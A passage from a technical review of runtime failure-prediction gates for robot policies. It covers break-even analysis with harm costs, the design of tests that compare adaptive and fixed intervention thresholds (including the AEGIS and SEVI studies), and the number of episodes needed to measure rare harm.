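The largest omission in this model is harm, because a failure only takes time and requires a reset, and the robot never breaks anything or hurts anyone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* contrasts surgery and shared assembly work, where early warnings may justify more false alarms, with logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check each alarm.

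The break-even formula can include this difference. Let $L$ be the average harm per failure, measured in resets, and $v$ the share of correct alarms that come early enough to prevent it. Each correct alarm then saves an extra $vL$ on average. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the new attempt may itself end in a harmful failure. On average there are $p/(1-p)$ failures for each completed task, so $C$ rises by $pL/(1-p)$. The new break-even rate is

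$$
f^*_L = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{D\,\big[c\,(T_f-t_d)+vL\big]}{1 + C + \frac{p}{1-p}L - c\,(T_s-t_{fa})}.
$$

The table applies it to steps-since-progress on OpenVLA-OFT, whose actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

| Average harm per failure, in resets | All harm prevented | 25% prevented | 5% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
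| 20 | 63.5% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 81.6% | 20.5% | 4.2% |

If every correct alarm prevented the harm, the detector would break even at an average harm of 0.6 resets per failure, for example if one failure in ten broke a part worth six resets. If only a quarter of correct alarms came in time, the average harm would have to be about 3.3 resets. The finding that no detector was worth acting on therefore applies to harmless failures, and even moderate damage could reverse it.

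The last column stays below 7.25%, however severe the harm. As $L$ grows, the break-even rate approaches $Dv$, the share of all failures in which the gate prevents the harm. A reset only gives the robot another attempt with the same risk, so stopping helps only if the share of failures in which the gate prevents harm exceeds the share of successes it interrupts. For this detector, at least 8.2% of correct alarms would have to come in time.

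The recorded runs cannot show whether the detector's alarms would prevent damage, because nothing in those runs caused any. The alarms came at step 133 on average, while the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for scripted recovery. If damage tends to happen soon after a run becomes unrecoverable, many of these alarms would come too late to prevent it.

The stop can also cause harm, for instance if the robot drops what it is carrying. That harm reduces the benefit of every correct alarm and adds to the loss from every false one. If a failure causes harm equal to 5 resets on average and a quarter of correct alarms come in time, a stop that causes harm equal to one reset would lower the break-even rate from 9.2% to 1.6%. Engineers would have to measure the harm from stopping on the actual robot, since a simulator may not reproduce how objects slip, fall and break.

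## Testing an adaptive or learned gate against a fixed threshold

A gate can be worth using even if its adaptive threshold adds nothing. Suppose a new gate has a better risk score, a gentler fallback and an adaptive threshold, and robots do less damage with it than with an older gate. Any of the three changes could be the reason. To test the threshold rule, engineers have to keep the policy, the risk score and the fallback the same and change only the rule that decides when a score is high enough to intervene.

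A learned gate often has no separate threshold that could be swapped for a fixed one. The closest comparison is to train a score on the same data and apply a fixed cut-off to it, much as Jiang and colleagues did in simulations of a robot that asks for help.

### The whole range of fixed thresholds

Engineers should choose the fixed threshold as carefully as the adaptive rule, using the same recorded executions, and then test both on new executions. Even so, a comparison with only one fixed threshold can be misleading, as in this made-up example.

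| Gate | Episodes with harm | Tasks completed | Episodes with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.7 | 3.0% | 84% | 4% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 1.6% | 82% | 10% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.3 | 0.8% | 76% | 20% |
| Adaptive threshold | 1.0% | 80% | 12% |

The adaptive gate prevents two thirds of the harm that occurs with a fixed threshold of 0.7, but it intervenes three times as often. A fairer comparison holds the intervention rate equal. A gate that picks its threshold at random before each episode, using 0.5 in 80% of episodes and 0.3 in the rest, intervenes in 12% of episodes, as the adaptive gate does. With the random gate, harm occurs in 1.44% of episodes and the robot completes 80.8% of its tasks. The adaptive gate prevents about 30% of that harm, but the robot completes slightly fewer tasks. That is an improvement only if one harmful episode is worse than about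 two unfinished tasks.

Engineers can compare an adaptive or learned gate with a fixed threshold by plotting harm against task success and intervention rate for the full range of fixed thresholds. They can find which alarms each threshold would raise from one set of runs in which the gate never intervenes. To measure harm and success, they need new runs at several thresholds, because an intervention changes the rest of the run.

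The range of fixed thresholds has to include one so high that the gate never acts. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which is the language-agent study by Vasudev and colleagues under another title, one agent answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly without interventions, and between 43% and 54% with six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9. An adaptive threshold that reached 56% would have beaten all six and still been worse than no gate. Accuracy also went from 51% to 43% and back to 51% over the three lowest thresholds, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

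Harm and success need separate measurements. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, point out that unsafe behaviour can persist even when a robot completes its task. A low harm rate can also be misleading. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a robot arm that chose at random among the actions its safety filter allowed had collisions in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a system that ranked actions by predicted risk but had no filter. However, the random version completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22% of episodes.

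Zhong and colleagues also tried to compare risk models at equal caution, by setting each model's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in validation data. Every model should then miss about 10% of collisions, but their published miss rates run from 14% for their own model to 88% for random scores. They explain that they measured misses on different data, which could account for a small gap but hardly for an 88% miss rate. Engineers therefore need to check that the gates catch the same share of collisions on the test data.

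### Simpler rules that might do as well

An adaptive gate may outperform a single fixed threshold only because some tasks normally produce higher scores than others. In that case, a separate fixed threshold for each task would work as well, without adjusting anything during execution. Even if these per-task thresholds match the adaptive gate on familiar tasks, the adaptive gate could still be useful on new tasks, for which nobody has set a threshold.

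The test should also include the two simple baselines that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used: a gate that acts at a set time and one that raises random alarms at the same rate. Beating random alarms is only a minimum requirement. If a gate chooses among several kinds of help, the random baseline should choose among them at random in fixed proportions, as *UniIntervene++* did.

### New tasks and related episodes

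The usual argument for an adaptive threshold is that a fixed one stops working when conditions change, so the test has to include such changes. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, compares pairs of episodes with the same task, starting state, instruction and random seed, and the robot carries out the same actions in both until something changes in one of them. The benchmark also counts episodes in which the robot never gets as far as the change. In a test of gates, excluding those episodes would give a misleading result, because a gate could avoid all the difficult cases by stopping every robot early.

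Episodes from the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so 700 episodes from ten tasks contain less information than 700 from different tasks. If $m$ is the number of episodes per task and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes, $n$ episodes are worth about

$$
\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
$$

independent ones. With 70 episodes per task and a correlation of only 0.05, 700 episodes are worth about 157.

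Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this effect for the steps-since-progress detector. When they resampled whole tasks instead of single episodes, the 95% interval for the resets it added per completed task widened from 0.0294–0.1392 to 0.0234–0.2793, doubling the upper limit. The detector still did worse than no gate.

Ten tasks are too few to estimate this kind of uncertainty well. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, recommends treating each complete run as one unit because every job depends on the state the last one left. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with few runs. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that for unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. A test of an adaptive gate should therefore add new tasks before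 adding repetitions of old ones.

### AEGIS: the same help at different times

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) uses controls to separate the effect of timing from the effect of extra help. In simulation, SmolVLA, a small VLA model, attempts ten LIBERO tasks while a trained network estimates the risk of failure from SmolVLA's internal activations. When this estimate exceeds a threshold, the stronger model π0.5 takes over for at least 30 steps. Overall, π0.5 controls 38% of all steps.

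Two control arms gave the strong policy, π0.5, about the same share of the steps as AEGIS did. The blind arm matched AEGIS in the number of handovers and their spread over the episode, but did not use the risk score. The random arm made handovers at the same rate but at random steps. In the always-strong arm, π0.5 controlled the whole episode.

| Arm | Weak policy's failures recovered, out of 646 | Weak policy's successes ruined, out of 54 | Success in all 700 episodes |
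|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy alone | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Blind handovers | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random handovers | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |
| Always strong | 206 (31.9%) | 8 | 36.0% |

AEGIS recovered about twice as many failures as either control with the same amount of help, so the risk score did improve the timing.

The design is paired, so every arm attempted the same 700 combinations of task, random seed and starting state. To compare two arms, the statistical test uses only the episodes in which their results differed, since the rest favour neither. It calculates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. AEGIS succeeded where random handovers failed in 49 episodes, and the reverse happened in 17.

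For blind handovers, the published split is 65 to 23, a difference of 42. That matches the difference in total successes (109 and 67) but not the difference in recovered failures (65 and 30), which is 35. The test therefore probably covers all 700 episodes, although Chen describes it as covering only the weak policy's failures.

Chen also pre-registered the analysis, fixing it before collecting the data. The plan set the number of episodes, the three main comparisons and the results that would count against the method. For example, the claim of selective help would fail if the strong policy controlled more than half of the steps. This makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Chen made some changes later, including changing the choice of tasks and repairing the risk network, but discloses them.

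The always-strong arm shows the most that help could achieve. It also allows a comparison that Chen did not make. Suppose the strong policy ran the whole episode in a random 38% of episodes and the weak policy ran the rest. On average, this would recover about 12.1% of the weak policy's failures, ruin three of its successes and succeed in 18.5% of all episodes. The strong policy would control no more of the steps than in AEGIS, because its episodes would more often end early in success. On these figures, AEGIS chooses handover moments better than chance, but giving the strong policy whole episodes at random would work better still. A likely reason is that the strong policy in AEGIS often takes over too late to save the task.

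The type of fallback also mattered. In another arm, the robot returned to an earlier checkpoint and replanned, which recovered 15.5% of the failures. This arm used only the weak policy according to the method section, but a strong one according to a later passage.

### Limits of the AEGIS result

The weak policy succeeded in only 54 episodes, so the experiment gives little information about how often handovers ruin a success. AEGIS ruined 10 of the 54, or 18.5%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 31%. By the rule that Vasudev and colleagues derived, AEGIS would raise the success rate only for a policy that fails more than

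$$
\frac{18.5}{10.1 + 18.5} \approx 65\%
$$

of the time, or between 48% and 76% given the uncertainty in the ruined successes. SmolVLA failed 92% of the time. With a policy that fails in 14% of episodes, the same rates would rescue about 1.4 episodes in 100 and ruin about 16. The rates would probably change with a better policy, but a test with so few successes cannot show by how much.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. AEGIS recovered 65.9% of failures in a pilot with 56 episodes per arm, but 10.1% in the main run. Chen attributes the drop to the pilot sample being small and easier. But the strong policy's success rate also fell, from about 95% in early trials to 36% in the main run, which suggests that some other condition changed.

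Results also varied between computers running the same simulation, and 212 of the 700 combinations had more than one recorded outcome. When Chen chose among these outcomes at random 2,000 times, AEGIS stayed ahead every time, but its median lead over blind handovers was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the main analysis. The main intervals also treat the 70 episodes of each task as independent.

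AEGIS is a preprint from the company that developed the method, and nobody has reported an independent replication or a test on a real robot. It also does not compare threshold rules, because its threshold varies over the episode and no arm used the same score with a constant threshold. Adding such an arm, with the constant threshold set so that the strong policy gets the same share of the steps in both arms, would directly test the adaptive threshold.

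### The case for a fixed threshold

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) provides some evidence that the exact threshold may not matter much. Its gate protects a robot arm while the arm's policy learns by trial and error. The gate hands control to a recovery policy when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty of that prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds separately for each task, using 50 successful and 50 failed executions, then raised or lowered both by 20% and measured the final success rate again.

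| Task | Risk threshold | Range tested | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.53 | Less than 8% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.73 | Less than 9% |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.78 | Less than 5% |

If a threshold only has to be roughly right, engineers have less reason to replace it with a complicated rule. A fixed threshold is also easier to test, since every robot applies the same limit in every state, and misleading feedback cannot shift it.

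However, Shithil and Liu report only how the shift affected success, not how it affected the number of unsafe events, which the gate is meant to prevent. The changes in success may not be small either. Adding uncertainty to the gate raised success by only four percentage points in both simulated tasks, so a change of almost 8% or 9% could be larger than that gain.

Changing the threshold by the same amount throughout a task also cannot show what an adaptive rule would achieve. A lower threshold might prevent failures during insertion but cause just as many during the approach, leaving the overall success rate unchanged. An adaptive rule could lower the threshold only during insertion, preventing those failures without adding any during the approach.

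The larger improvement in *SEVI* came from adding an uncertainty score to the risk score. On the real robot, the gate that used risk alone averaged 32 unsafe events per three-hour training session, and the final policy succeeded in 66% of attempts. With uncertainty added, there were 15 unsafe events per session and the success rate was 83%. The recovery policy was the same in both cases. But adding a second condition makes the gate act in more states, and a lower threshold on risk alone would have done that too. Without results over a range of thresholds, it is unclear how much of the gain came from measuring uncertainty.

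### How many episodes rare harm requires

Even success rates near 50% take many episodes to measure precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points with ten episodes and about ±10 with 100. With 600 episodes per version, Zhong and colleagues could confirm a 7-point improvement in success rate but not a 3-point one.

Harm is usually much rarer than failure. To tell harm rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each gate needs about

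$$
n = 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

independent episodes. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Episodes per gate |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 1% and 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

To show that an adaptive threshold halves a 1% harm rate, engineers would need about 9,400 episodes, split between the adaptive and fixed gates. At two minutes per episode, one robot would have to run continuously for 13 days.

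If a gate completes $n$ test episodes with no harm, its true harm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If two gates each complete 300 episodes without harm, both rates could be anywhere between zero and about 1%, so the result cannot show which gate is safer. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) gives a similar example for task success. If two policies had the same result in all 3,000 test scenarios, the true success rate of one could still be up to 0.23 percentage points lower. That limit is wider than $3/n$ because it allows for 25 simultaneous comparisons.

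Pairing can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the adaptive gate prevents half of the harm and never causes any that the fixed gate would have avoided, about 1,600 pairs are enough to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate. The reduction is smaller if each gate prevents some harm that the other does not. Larger differences require few enough episodes to test even on real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives a figure of 57 matched pairs for a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate.

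Engineers can also check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, if the test accounts for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such tests needed up to 70% fewer episodes than fixed-size tests. They finished sooner with detailed measures of task progress than with success or failure alone.

Detailed measures of danger, such as contact force or the closest distance to an obstacle, could also reduce the number of episodes needed, but they may not match actual harm. In Tomashevskiy's driving simulations, the cars with the CPSS gate had fewer collisions, yet at the third level of traffic variation their reported minimum distance to other vehicles or boundaries was shorter in all four tasks. If those figures are correct, an engineer who judged the gate by minimum distance would have rejected it.

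Engineers can also test mostly in dangerous situations. If harm occurs in 10% of these episodes instead of 1%, detecting a drop to 5% takes about 430 episodes per gate. The result applies only to the chosen situations, so engineers have to estimate how often the robot will meet them at work. They also need ordinary episodes to measure false alarms.

### How the main studies compare

The table lists what each study's comparison included. A fixed-threshold arm counts fully only if it used the same risk score and fallback as the adaptive or learned gate and the researchers calibrated or tuned it. Intervention rates count as matched only if the researchers made them equal on purpose. The hardware column covers comparisons between gates, not demonstrations of a single gate. No study meets all four conditions.

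| Study | Tuned fixed-threshold arm | Matched intervention rates | Comparison on hardware | Harm measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* | Yes, at ten false-alarm targets | No | Yes, on recorded executions | No |
| Xu and colleagues, STAC with a band | Yes, one threshold | No | No | No |
| *CheckVLA* | Partly, a constant threshold without conformal calibration | No | No | No |
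| Hoque and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger | No, fixed thresholds on another score | No | Yes | No |
| Tomashevskiy, CPSS | No, only the policy without a gate | No | No | Collisions |
| Chen and Chandra, AlphaAdj | Partly, mainly the lowest and highest settings | No | No | Collisions |
| Tang and Zhi, AutoIntervene | No, other gates with other scores | No | Yes | No |
| Miller and colleagues | No, gates based on forecasts | No | No | Safety violations |
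| Cao, Zhao and colleagues, AutoSafe | Partly, a hard switch at five limits | No | No | Safety violations |
| Jiang and colleagues | Partly, same predictions in simulation only | No | Yes | No |
| *UniIntervene++* | No, a random choice in fixed proportions | No | Yes | No |
| Chen, AEGIS | No, blind and random handovers | Yes | No | No |
| Shithil and Liu, SEVI | Fixed thresholds only, no adaptive arm | No | Yes | Unsafe events |
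| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, RESCUE | Fixed thresholds only, no adaptive arm | Yes, with random alarms | No | No, only time and resets |
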